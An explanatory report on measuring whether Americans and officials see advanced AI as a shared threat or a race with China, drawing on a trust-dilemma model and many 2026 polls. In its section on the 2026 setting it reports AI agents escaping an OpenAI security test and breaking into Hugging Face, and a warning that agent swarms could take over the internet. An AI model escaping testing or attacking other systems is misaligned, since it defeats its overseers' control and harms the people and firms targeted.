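# Measuring whether publics and elites see AI as a shared threat or a rivalry

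## What is being measured, and how

Researchers in public opinion and foreign policy study how people and governments see advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in relation to other countries. Some see a danger that all countries share, some see a contest that one country will win (chiefly between the United States and China), and some see both. Interest in the answers rests on the claim that rival states might hold back AI development together if they came to fear AI itself, and not only each other's AI.

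In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states considering a race to artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks) face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma: each would prefer that nobody raced, and each will race only if it expects the others to. For the sake of argument, they accept the premises of people who want to race: that the first state to build such a system would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On these premises, a rival facing decisive defeat would have reason to attack the project before its completion. A system able to overcome a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its builder if the builder lost control of it. If someone did control it, they would hold more power at home than a democracy could probably survive.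 Winning therefore looks much worse than supporters of a race suppose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws the same inference about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) and concludes that cooperation is "far from unrealistic" once the leading nations understand the risks.

A textbook two-player game makes the conditions exact. Take one state, and let $R$ be the value it puts on both sides holding back, $W$ on racing while the rival holds back, $B$ on both racing, and $L$ on holding back while the rival races. If the state gives probability $p$ to the rival's holding back, restraint is the better choice when

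$$p(R - W) > (1 - p)(B - L)$$

In a prisoner's dilemma $W$ is larger than $R$ and $B$ is larger than $L$, so the left side is negative and restraint is never the better choice, however much the state trusts its rival. In a trust dilemma $R$ is larger than $W$, and the decision depends on $p$ and on how the loss from falling behind rather than racing alongside, $B - L$, compares with the gain from restraint, $R - W$. If the loss and the gain are equal, the state needs to think the rival more likely than not to comply. If the loss is four times the gain, the state needs to be more than 80 percent sure.

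Fear of AI itself lowers $W$, because the winner is harmed too. Fear of the rival lowers $L$. A government can have both fears at once, in which case it wants a deal but is terrified that the rival will cheat. Measuring only the fear of AI therefore leaves out half of the inequality.

The game also separates two policies that are both called a "slowdown": unilateral restraint, in which one country limits its own AI development whatever others do, and mutual restraint, in which rival countries each limit theirs on condition that the others do. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind. He infers that lasting restraint of almost any kind requires verification, which lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Under the scheme he describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing,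 gather AI chips into monitored data centres, and let their rivals confirm that they had done so. In the game, verification raises $p$, and without it even a very frightened state might race.

Rivals sometimes accept common limits. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the November 2024 agreement between the United States and China to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Two years later, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement addresses the harder problem of limiting how capable AI systems may become.

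### Two scales

The shared-threat view is the belief that advanced AI endangers one's own country and its rivals alike, whoever builds it. The rivalry view is the belief that AI is a contest between states in which one side's lead is the other's loss. A person can hold both views or neither, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. A quick test for the shared-threat view is whether the person would still worry if their own country built the system. For the rivalry view, the test is whether they would worry about a perfectly obedient system in the rival's hands.

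A person can see AI as both a shared threat and a rivalry. A retired naval officer, for example, might think that an AI beyond human control could kill Americans and Chinese alike, and also that a Chinese lead would put Taiwan at Beijing's mercy. She would score high on both scales, and might well accept a treaty with inspectors but reject a pause that only her own side keeps. A nurse who believes that nobody can control such systems, and who doesn't care which country builds them, would score high only on the shared-threat scale. He may see even unilateral restraint as sensible, since it would mean one fewer dangerous project.

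A factory owner who thinks runaway machines are fiction, but expects the country with the best AI to dictate terms of trade for decades, has only the rivalry view. Trump came close to this position in September 2026. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) records that he likened fears of AI to hoaxes and said the United States should not cooperate with China on the technology because the United States was "leading by a lot". By November he was conceding that AI had some "bad elements" to manage. Both views are matters of degree, and few people are at zero on either scale. An accountant who regards AI as an overpriced spreadsheet helper with little consequence for world politics has neither view, but pollsters will still ask her opinion.

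People often seem to hold two pictures of AI at once. The FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies how people understand public issues, found that people use two mindsets about AI, inevitable progress and inevitable apocalypse, according to a member of its team in The Contrarian's *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*. These mindsets don't quite match the two scales here, but answers may likewise depend on which picture of AI the question brings to mind.

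Separate poll totals can't show how many people hold both views. If 55 percent fear AI and 55 percent want to beat China, the overlap could be as small as 10 percent of the sample. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, asked 2,000 American adults to rate several matters out of ten. 78 percent gave oversight of highly capable AI a 6 or more, and 72 percent gave the same to American leadership in AI, so at least half must have rated both that highly. Finding the exact share requires a table of how each person answered both questions.

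The rivalry view may combine two attitudes, wanting the US to lead in AI and fearing that China will. Sargent and colleagues asked how important American leadership in AI was, and separately how concerned respondents would be if China led. The totals for the two questions were almost identical, but the answers correlated at only 0.56, so either one accounts for just under a third of the variation in the other. People who valued American leadership more were more willing to name some institution to run advanced AI, rather than answer "none of the above". People worried about China leaned specifically toward the US government and private firms. The two attitudes are closely related, but a poll that asks about only one can mislead readers about the other.

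### Fear, slowing down and a deal

Poll reports often conflate fear of AI, the wish for slower development, and support for an agreement with a rival. A person can hold any one of these attitudes without the others.

Survey questions about fear of AI need to specify what people fear, because some fears, such as losing one's job, indicate neither a shared threat nor a rivalry. The poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had separate questions about AI models acting on their own to harm people and about people using the models to harm others. Only the first clearly fits the shared-threat view. A respondent who worries about misuse may be picturing a Chinese military hacker, and that worry belongs on the rivalry scale.

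A wish for slower development may come from any of these fears, or from dislike of data centres. It also doesn't specify who should slow down. Most Americans polled by CBS News wanted AI to slow down, not stop, and most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. The answers don't show which possibility respondents had in mind, or whether they had thought about it. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center, a partnership between the news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago. That poll also asked about speed, human control and competition with China separately, so no respondent had to trade one off against another.

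Support for a deal depends on beliefs that have little to do with AI, such as whether China would keep its word, whether inspectors could tell if it didn't, and whether treaties work. Someone with no fear of AI might support an agreement because it constrains China, while someone very afraid of AI might oppose one because he expects China to cheat. The useful questions measure conditional support, meaning support for a policy that depends on a stated condition, such as China accepting the same limits.

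Even a careful survey can measure a different attitude from the one its designers wanted to study. Sargent and colleagues wanted to know what kind of AI governance Americans would accept, but asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" advanced systems, because people find that easier to think about than the structure of governance. Someone could trust a multinational partnership to run a powerful AI without agreeing that anyone should refrain from building it.

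### Samples and margins of error

Pollsters recruit a probability panel at random, usually from a list of home addresses, so that nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of being invited. AP-NORC normally uses such a panel. An opt-in sample comes from people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small rewards. YouGov, which conducted the CBS poll, uses opt-in samples, selecting and weighting respondents to resemble the country.

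Weighting means counting some answers for more than others. If a sample has too few young men, each young man in it counts for more than one person. The RAND panel uses a method called raking. The statistician adjusts the weights to match the census on gender by age, then gender by race, then gender by education, then income by household size, and repeats the cycle until all four match at once. CBS and YouGov also weighted by vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting can correct only the imbalances the pollster thought of. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, that difference will bias a poll about AI, and the margin of error won't include it.

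The margin of error covers only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, it is at most $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$ at 95 percent confidence. CBS interviewed 2,051 adults, which gives 2.2 points. The published figure is 2.5, and the increase is about what one would expect from weighting, which leaves the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,500. For an opt-in sample, even this figure assumes that the weighted volunteers resemble people drawn by chance. Subgroups have larger margins, such as 4.4 points for 500 Republicans before any weighting. When two polls each have a margin of 2.5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 3.5, so a three-point change from one month to the next may be due to chance.

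### Questions, experiments and statements

Wording usually affects answers more than sampling does. Agree/disagree questions inflate support for whatever statement they contain, because some people agree with almost anything an interviewer puts to them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. Surveys that use this format are therefore too likely to report majorities for "America must win the AI race" and for "all countries should slow AI down together."

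A forced choice, which makes the respondent pick one of two or more options, removes that problem but creates another. Suppose the options are "AI is a danger to all countries" and "AI is a race that we must win". The naval officer, who believes both, has to drop one, and the accountant, who believes neither, has to invent a belief. The nation then looks divided into two camps because of how the question was asked. Forced choices are better suited to policies than to beliefs, because a government has to either sign an agreement or not. Ratings out of ten let respondents express both views, but don't force them to prioritize, since they can give a 10 to everything on the list.

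A survey experiment measures how wording changes people's answers. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts or questions, so differences between the groups' answers can come only from what they read or from chance. In this field, one group typically reads a common-threat framing, which presents AI as a danger to all countries, and another reads a race framing, which presents it as a competition with a rival state. Most of these experiments measure responses minutes after the reading, so they provide much better evidence of a text's immediate effect than of whether that effect lasts.

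Researchers code the public statements of leaders and experts, since people such as presidents don't join survey panels. They collect speeches and documents, write rules for what counts as a shared-threat or a rivalry remark, and have at least two people apply the rules independently. If the coders agree on 85 of 100 statements and would have agreed on 60 by chance, Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is $(0.85 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60)$, or about 0.63, which is decent but not strong.

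The texts being coded can also be unreliable. In November 2026 Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed a certain kind of AI regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) gives his word as "globalist", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives it as "robust". A coder would record "globalist" as hostility to international rules and "robust" as hostility to strong rules of any kind, and only a recording can settle which he said. Even a correct transcript doesn't show what a speaker believes. Trump and his allies dismiss the laboratories' warnings as overblown or self-serving, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Whether or not they are right, both company heads and presidents speak for effect.

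Whoever pays for a poll deserves the same suspicion. The sponsor picks the questions, the text before them and the results to publish, even though the interviews may be identical because commercial pollsters work for newspapers, campaign groups and companies alike. A group that wants a pause can open with a paragraph on extinction, and an industry association can open with one on Chinese data centres. Campaigners know that wording matters, and the FrameWorks piece in The Contrarian openly advises supporters of regulation on which words to avoid. A neutral pollster has less reason to steer answers, though a news organisation still wants results that make a headline. With a sponsored poll, it helps to read the whole questionnaire in order and to give extra weight to results the sponsor would not have wanted.

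### The setting in 2026

The date of a poll matters more than usual, because 2026 gave people new reasons for seeing AI both as a shared threat and as a rivalry. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a security test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI admitted (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). California later sued OpenAI. Its complaint includes the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control during testing, but these are not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the claims (International Business Times UK, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). In September Dario Amodei, head of the rival laboratory Anthropic, called for slower AI development and warned that a more capable swarm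 of such agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months (International Business Times UK, 2026, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call. Two days later Trump refused, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). CBS and YouGov did their interviews that same week, from 16 to 18 September. RAND did its interviews in March and April 2025, before any of this happened.

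## How many Americans see AI as a danger to humanity

That autumn, three polling teams besides CBS News and YouGov asked American adults whether AI might destroy humanity or threaten its survival, all within about a month of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Their headline figures were 73, 63 and 33 percent. Most of the difference comes from which answers each figure includes.

### Three headline figures

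The news site Politico commissioned the earliest of the three polls from Public First, a London research firm. From 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay, the firm asked 2,064 adults online about the risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate", a total of 63 percent, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Trump and Harris voters chose "almost certain" equally often, but Harris voters were more likely to see a significant risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

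In a telephone poll, Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its report, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, and the margin of error is 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

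ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos ran the last of these polls, from 9 to 13 October, with 2,545 adults from a probability panel. They asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC's own write-up carried by The Pulse of NH, reports that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. "High risk" was the top answer, so the other 67 percent includes people who saw a lower risk as well as people who saw none.

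### Where each poll draws the line

An earlier poll helps to fill in the scale. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in, and 27 percent of them thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports. Sorted by size, the possible headlines look like this:

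| Who counts as worried | Share (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Those who call AI's destruction of humanity "almost certain" | 17 | The Express Tribune |
| Those who think extinction from AI likely (voters only) | 27 | Jain |
| Those who see a "high risk" of extinction | 33 | The Pulse of NH |
| Those who see at least a "significant" risk | 37 | The Express Tribune |
| Those who are "very concerned" about human survival | 38 | Quinnipiac University |
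| Those who see at least a "moderate" risk | 63 | The Express Tribune |
| Those who are at least "somewhat concerned" | 73 | Quinnipiac University |

Each poll's headline figure can be treated as the share of adults whose worry about AI exceeds some cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises that share even if nobody has changed their mind. At the strict end, Politico's top two answers total 37 percent and Quinnipiac's "very concerned" is 38 percent, a difference well within the margins of error, while ABC's figure is 33 percent. The three autumn polls span 5 points on this stricter measure, compared with 40 points for their headline figures.

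The shares who dismissed the danger were also similar, at 22 percent for Politico and 25 percent for Quinnipiac. Together, the polls suggest that somewhat more than a third of American adults that autumn thought the danger was grave, about a quarter dismissed it, and the rest were in between or had no opinion. The agreement is more convincing because the three teams reached people in different ways. If people who answer online polls were unusually frightened of AI, for example, Public First's strict figure should have been well above Quinnipiac's.

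Question wording may explain some of the remaining ten-point gap between Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73, since "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give and few people would rule out that future AI could "potentially" threaten anyone. The handling of people with no opinion may matter more. Politico's published answers leave about 15 percent of the sample unaccounted for, against 2 percent for Quinnipiac, whose telephone interviewers probably got more people to give an opinion. If all 15 percent were "don't know" answers, excluding them raises Politico's figure to 74 percent, the same as Quinnipiac's when calculated that way. But on the strict measure, the same correction widens the gap, changing Politico's 37 percent to 44 and Quinnipiac's 38 to 39, so the closeness of the original figures is partly luck.

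How concerned people are about an outcome also differs from how likely they think it is. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objects that asking people how concerned they are is ambiguous, because respondents can't tell whether to factor in how likely the outcome is. A mother who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent may be very concerned, since even 2 percent is a lot when her children and everyone else's would die. A fatalist who puts it at 60 percent may have stopped worrying. Public First's wording is closer to measuring how likely people think the outcome is, though a "significant" risk could mean one in twenty to one respondent and one in three to another.

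ABC's figure may be the lowest of the strict ones because its respondents also rated a list of more familiar consequences. Of those respondents, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54 percent of greater economic inequality. Someone who calls hacking a high risk may feel that extinction deserves a lower rating. Similarly, when YouGov asked about several ways humanity might end in April 2023, at least four worried more Americans than AI did.

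### Whether Americans mean a shared danger

Human extinction would affect every country, but none of these survival questions specified who would build or control the AI. One respondent may imagine a system escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco, while another imagines China using an AI weapon without restraint, and both can truthfully answer "very concerned". The first has a reason to want limits on every laboratory, but the second may want American laboratories to work faster.

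Quinnipiac came closer to separating the two by asking adults which concerned them more. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 percent had no opinion. On Quinnipiac's survival question, 73 percent of adults were concerned. Even if that group included everyone who chose agents, at least 40 percent of all adults, more than half of those concerned about survival, did not choose agents as the greater concern.

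Many of the 52 percent who answered "people" may have had a foreign rival in mind, but the question didn't ask which people they feared, and others may have meant Americans. In the same poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, a slight majority had told Quinnipiac that they opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, in interviews that followed reports of the Pentagon using Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). A person who distrusts Silicon Valley or the Pentagon could answer "people" without thinking about China. So could a person who fears that a terrorist will use AI to design a plague, a danger that Washington and Beijing share. It would therefore be a mistake to count all 52 percent as seeing AI as a rivalry.

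The 33 percent is easier to interpret, because a system that nobody controls is dangerous whichever country built it. But it counts only people who ranked that fear first. In a CBS News poll a week earlier, most adults worried about AI models acting on their own, and even more worried about people misusing them, so many must have had both fears. A third of adults is therefore a reasonable low estimate of how many Americans fear AI itself, and the true share could be well over half.

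ABC's 73 percent figure for hacking also mixes the two fears, because some of those people were presumably thinking of rogue agents and others of foreign hackers.

### The trend since 2023

Only a repeated question can show whether fear has grown, because different questions set different cut-offs for who counts as afraid. YouGov has the longest series on extinction, asking how concerned people are that AI will bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". On 3 April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent were somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent (YouGov, 2023). On 20 November, the total was 43 percent of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023).

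The share of Americans concerned about extinction then fell to 36 percent in YouGov's survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, as MarketingProfs reports. That was ten points lower than in the first poll, a fall far too large to be chance. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49 percent were concerned, so the fear wasn't limited to people unfamiliar with the subject. The overall share was 37 percent in March 2025 and had risen to 43 percent by June, with 16 percent very concerned, according to YouGov (2025). After two years of rapid progress in AI, Americans were about as worried about extinction as they had been at the end of 2023.

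The early figures may be high partly because of question order. In April 2023, the extinction question came last in a three-question survey, and the first two questions could have made respondents more pessimistic. November's figure was nearly as high, though, so question order probably isn't the whole explanation.

The change by 2026 is clearest by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while concern among conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. If liberals make up roughly three in ten adults, their change alone adds nearly 6 points to the national total. If no other group changed, the total would be around 50 percent, the highest in the series but only modestly above the 2023 level.

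Answers to questions about AI's general effects have shifted more, and pollsters repeat these questions more often. The share of Americans telling YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. The share telling Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Neither question is about extinction or other countries. Someone worried about her job or her son's homework could answer "more harm" and may have no view on whether AI threatens humanity's survival.

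The polls differ on when opinion soured. Gallup (2026), in its yearly survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, whereas YouGov's figures were already worsening in the first half of 2025. Gallup's questions cover AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs, so the two firms may have measured different attitudes. The most recent readings from both show opinion worsening.

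It is unclear whether Americans became more afraid of AI in the summer and autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. In the same poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the rise from 36 percent in August was small enough to be chance. The title of a YouGov report based on interviews from 18 to 21 September makes a stronger claim: *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

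On Quinnipiac's question about daily life, the share answering "more harm than good" changed little, from 55 percent in March to 53 percent in late September, despite an AI break-in, a public resignation at Anthropic and a plea from the heads of the leading laboratories. Fear of extinction may have risen, from 27 percent in The Argument's June poll to 33 percent in ABC's October poll. But The Argument asked registered voters whether extinction was likely, while ABC asked all adults whether the risk was high, and those differences alone could easily produce a six-point gap.

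## Whether Americans would slow down if China might get ahead

Since at least 2024, American pollsters have asked the public to weigh caution about AI against speed or a lead over China. More people usually choose caution, but the margin seems to depend on which downsides of caution the pollsters describe.

### How much Americans care about leading

In late June 2026, 43 percent of American adults thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 people. In Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 22 percent answered extremely important, 21 percent very, 34 percent somewhat, 13 percent not too and 9 percent not at all. In total, 77 percent thought it at least somewhat important.

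That looser total is close to what other pollsters have found. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. In that survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 85 percent agreed that a global competition was under way. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China in AI, according to an Arabic-language news report, Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether Americans see AI as a must-win contest. Pew's stricter count suggests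 less enthusiasm, with about four in ten caring a lot about leading, a third caring somewhat, and a fifth not caring much.

The AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026 also used a strict cut-off, counting only those who called a goal extremely or very important. It asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control that highly, about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did so for competing with countries like China. If the figures were 80 percent for human control and 47 percent for competition, at least 27 percent of adults rated both highly, which is more than half of those who rated competition highly.

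Younger Americans seem to care less about leading in AI and to be warier of developing it quickly. Only 26 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 56 percent of those 65 and over. AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than people 60 and over.

Few Americans think their country leads in AI. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in AI, 36 percent said China, 12 percent said the United States, 18 percent said the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" is a minority view even among Republicans, 17 percent of whom put the United States ahead. These beliefs complicate any question about giving up the lead, since most respondents don't think the United States has one or don't know whether it does.

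### The price of caution

Pollsters have asked Americans to weigh caution on AI against different trade-offs. Gallup and SCSP asked whether the government should maintain safety rules even if that meant slower development. Quinnipiac asked a similar question about independent safety standards, then asked what US AI companies should do about the pace of their work. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll from December 2025 that asked respondents to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China.

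Three poll questions asked about stricter AI rules or a slowdown that could weaken America's position. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive, and 2,702 voters in April 2026 about stricter rules that might give China the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports both results. The Politico poll of September 2026 asked about slowing down and possibly falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary that respondents were "split".

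| The cautious option | Its stated price, or the alternative | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for, 9% for speed first | Vigers and Lall |
| Require companies to meet independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against | Quinnipiac University |
| US companies stop, or slow down, until safety can be evaluated | Alternatives: keep the current pace, or speed up | 77% stop or slow, 19% keep pace or speed up | Elbalad |
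| Develop AI carefully | Alternative: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Balara |
| Stricter rules at home (2025) | American companies less competitive globally | Majority for | Swartz |
| Stricter rules (2026) | Possibly ceding the lead to China | Majority for | Swartz |
| Slow down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split | Goddard |

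Americans prefer caution by about nine to one when it would only take more time. When caution could weaken America's position, a majority still prefers it in Change Research's polling, but there is no clear majority in Politico's. Swartz gives no percentages for either result, so the Change Research majority could be 51 percent or 70 percent.

The pattern suggests that Americans mind losing to China more than they mind waiting for better AI, but it doesn't prove this, because the questions differ in other ways too. Change Research asked voters about rules, whereas Politico asked adults about slowing down, and plenty of people like rules but would be reluctant to slow an industry. Timing doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the Politico poll followed the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's appeal, which should have made people more willing to slow down.

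Asking the same people the same question twice avoids some of these problems. America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, did this in an older survey. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 percent preferred policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this "a 14% increase" over the first time it asked. That could mean a rise of 14 percentage points from 19 percent, which would be a big change for one consideration to produce, or a 14 percent rise from about 29 percent, which would be a small one. Either way, two-thirds didn't choose the fastest development. The method probably exaggerates the effect, since people who are asked the same question again after hearing one side's argument can guess which answer the pollster expects to change.

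The Fox News result shows that mentioning China isn't enough to make most voters favor speed. Four-fifths chose careful development even though the alternative was meant to keep the country ahead of China. But the wording presented China only as a reason to hurry and didn't include a warning that careful development would put China ahead, so respondents could choose it while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway. The careful option also mentioned managing risks "to the U.S.", which might include Chinese hackers as well as AI that escapes human control.

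The prospect of falling behind matters more than AP-NORC's results would suggest. Its respondents rated competing with China slightly below promoting innovation, and innovation itself ranks below safeguards in other polls. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent put safety before staying at the front of the innovation race, according to Elbalad. Fox News found in May 2026 that most voters would put protecting the public interest before promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). People may dislike losing a position more than they value competing for it. Or many people may think of trade when they hear "competing with China" and of danger when they hear "falling behind."

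### Rules, pauses and slower work

The 80 percent majority for safety rules is weaker evidence about restraint than it looks. Gallup asked respondents to choose between *maintaining* rules and *reducing* them, so anyone who prefers to leave things as they are had a reason to choose the cautious option. Vigers and Lall note that the survey didn't explore which rules people wanted to keep. A data security rule, such as a requirement to encrypt customers' data, would scarcely delay a more powerful model. But SCSP, Gallup's partner on the survey, had little reason to seek this result. There is no sign that Americans have warmed to AI since. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that when the same partners surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, trust in AI was still low and optimism about its economic effects had fallen.

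Quinnipiac's question about pace is closer to restraint, and it usefully specified who would slow down by asking what AI companies *in the U.S.* should do. Thirty percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, 47 percent said they should slow down for the same purpose, 14 percent wanted the current pace and 5 percent wanted to go faster. Taken literally, these answers mean that 77 percent supported unilateral restraint. But few of them can have seen it that way, because the options didn't mention a rival who would carry on.

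The reason given in the question probably raised support too. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in an AP-NORC poll conducted during the same days, 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. That is 13 points below Quinnipiac's 77 percent, too large a difference to be chance. AP-NORC asked only about speed, while Quinnipiac's question gave a reason for slowing down and a point at which the slowdown would end, so someone who found the current speed about right might still agree to wait for a safety check.

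Answers about stopping AI depend just as much on context. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. A week later, 30 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should stop, but that stop applied to powerful systems and would last only until someone had evaluated them. A person could support that and still want their hospital to use AI to read scans. The two polls are compatible, but a campaigner could use either one to give a misleading account of how many Americans want a halt.

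### How far behind, and for how long

None of the questions about falling behind specify how far. "Ceding the lead in AI to China" could mean that American models trail Chinese ones by three months for a year and some American firms lose export orders, or that China keeps its lead for a decade and gains the ability to disable American satellites at will. A respondent might accept the first in exchange for safety but consider the second a catastrophe, so her answer depends on which one comes to mind.

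The questions also leave out the odds. Change Research's voters were told that stricter rules would *potentially* cede the lead, and Politico's respondents that the country might *potentially* fall behind. Someone who reads this as a one-in-ten chance faces a much easier choice than someone who reads it as nearly certain. The questions don't specify the size of the benefit either. Rules that cut the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent would justify a far larger sacrifice than rules that cut it to 9 percent.

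Quinnipiac's wording, "until their safety can be evaluated", could mean two weeks of testing before each release, or an indefinite halt if experts can't agree on a test. A short delay does little harm even if China ignores it, but a long one gives China time to catch up and then pull ahead. How far behind the United States would end up therefore depends partly on the length of the pause.

These omissions matter when applying the results to the game in the first section. A person who wants strict limits even if China takes the lead ranks $L$ (holding back while the rival races) above $B$ (both racing). If she also prefers joint restraint to winning alone, holding back is the better choice for her however little she trusts China, even without a treaty or inspectors.

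Some Americans do think like this. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who took part in the AP-NORC poll, told a reporter that she didn't understand the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But Change Research's result doesn't establish that a majority would hold back whatever China does. Many of its respondents probably imagined losing only a little ground, or having a small chance of losing a lot. Others may have thought the US had no lead to lose, since Pew's survey two months later suggests that about a third of Americans thought China was already ahead.

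### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent wanted American companies to slow down or stop and 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China. At least 46 percent of adults must therefore have said both, which is at least two-thirds of those who thought competing with China was important. This overlap makes it unlikely that the CBS News poll's majorities for slower AI development and for developing it faster than China were largely different people, although the CBS figures alone don't rule that out.

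Whether the two wishes are compatible depends on how fast each country is moving now. Let $u$ be the present speed of AI development in the United States and $c$ the speed in China, and let $u'$ and $c'$ be the speeds a respondent would like to see. Wanting the United States to slow down means $u' < u$. Wanting it to be faster than China means $u' > c'$. So

$$c' < u' < u$$

If the United States is the faster of the two today, it can slow down somewhat and still outpace China, even if China keeps its current pace. If it isn't, the respondent's wishes can be met only if China slows down as well.

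In Gallup and SCSP's 2025 survey, 12 percent of adults thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, 34 percent thought it was keeping pace, 22 percent thought it was falling behind, and 32 percent were unsure. Of those with an opinion, only the 12 percent who thought it was moving ahead could expect it to slow down somewhat on its own and still lead. For the 56 percent who thought it was keeping pace or falling behind, slowing down and leading are compatible only if the leading rivals slow down too.

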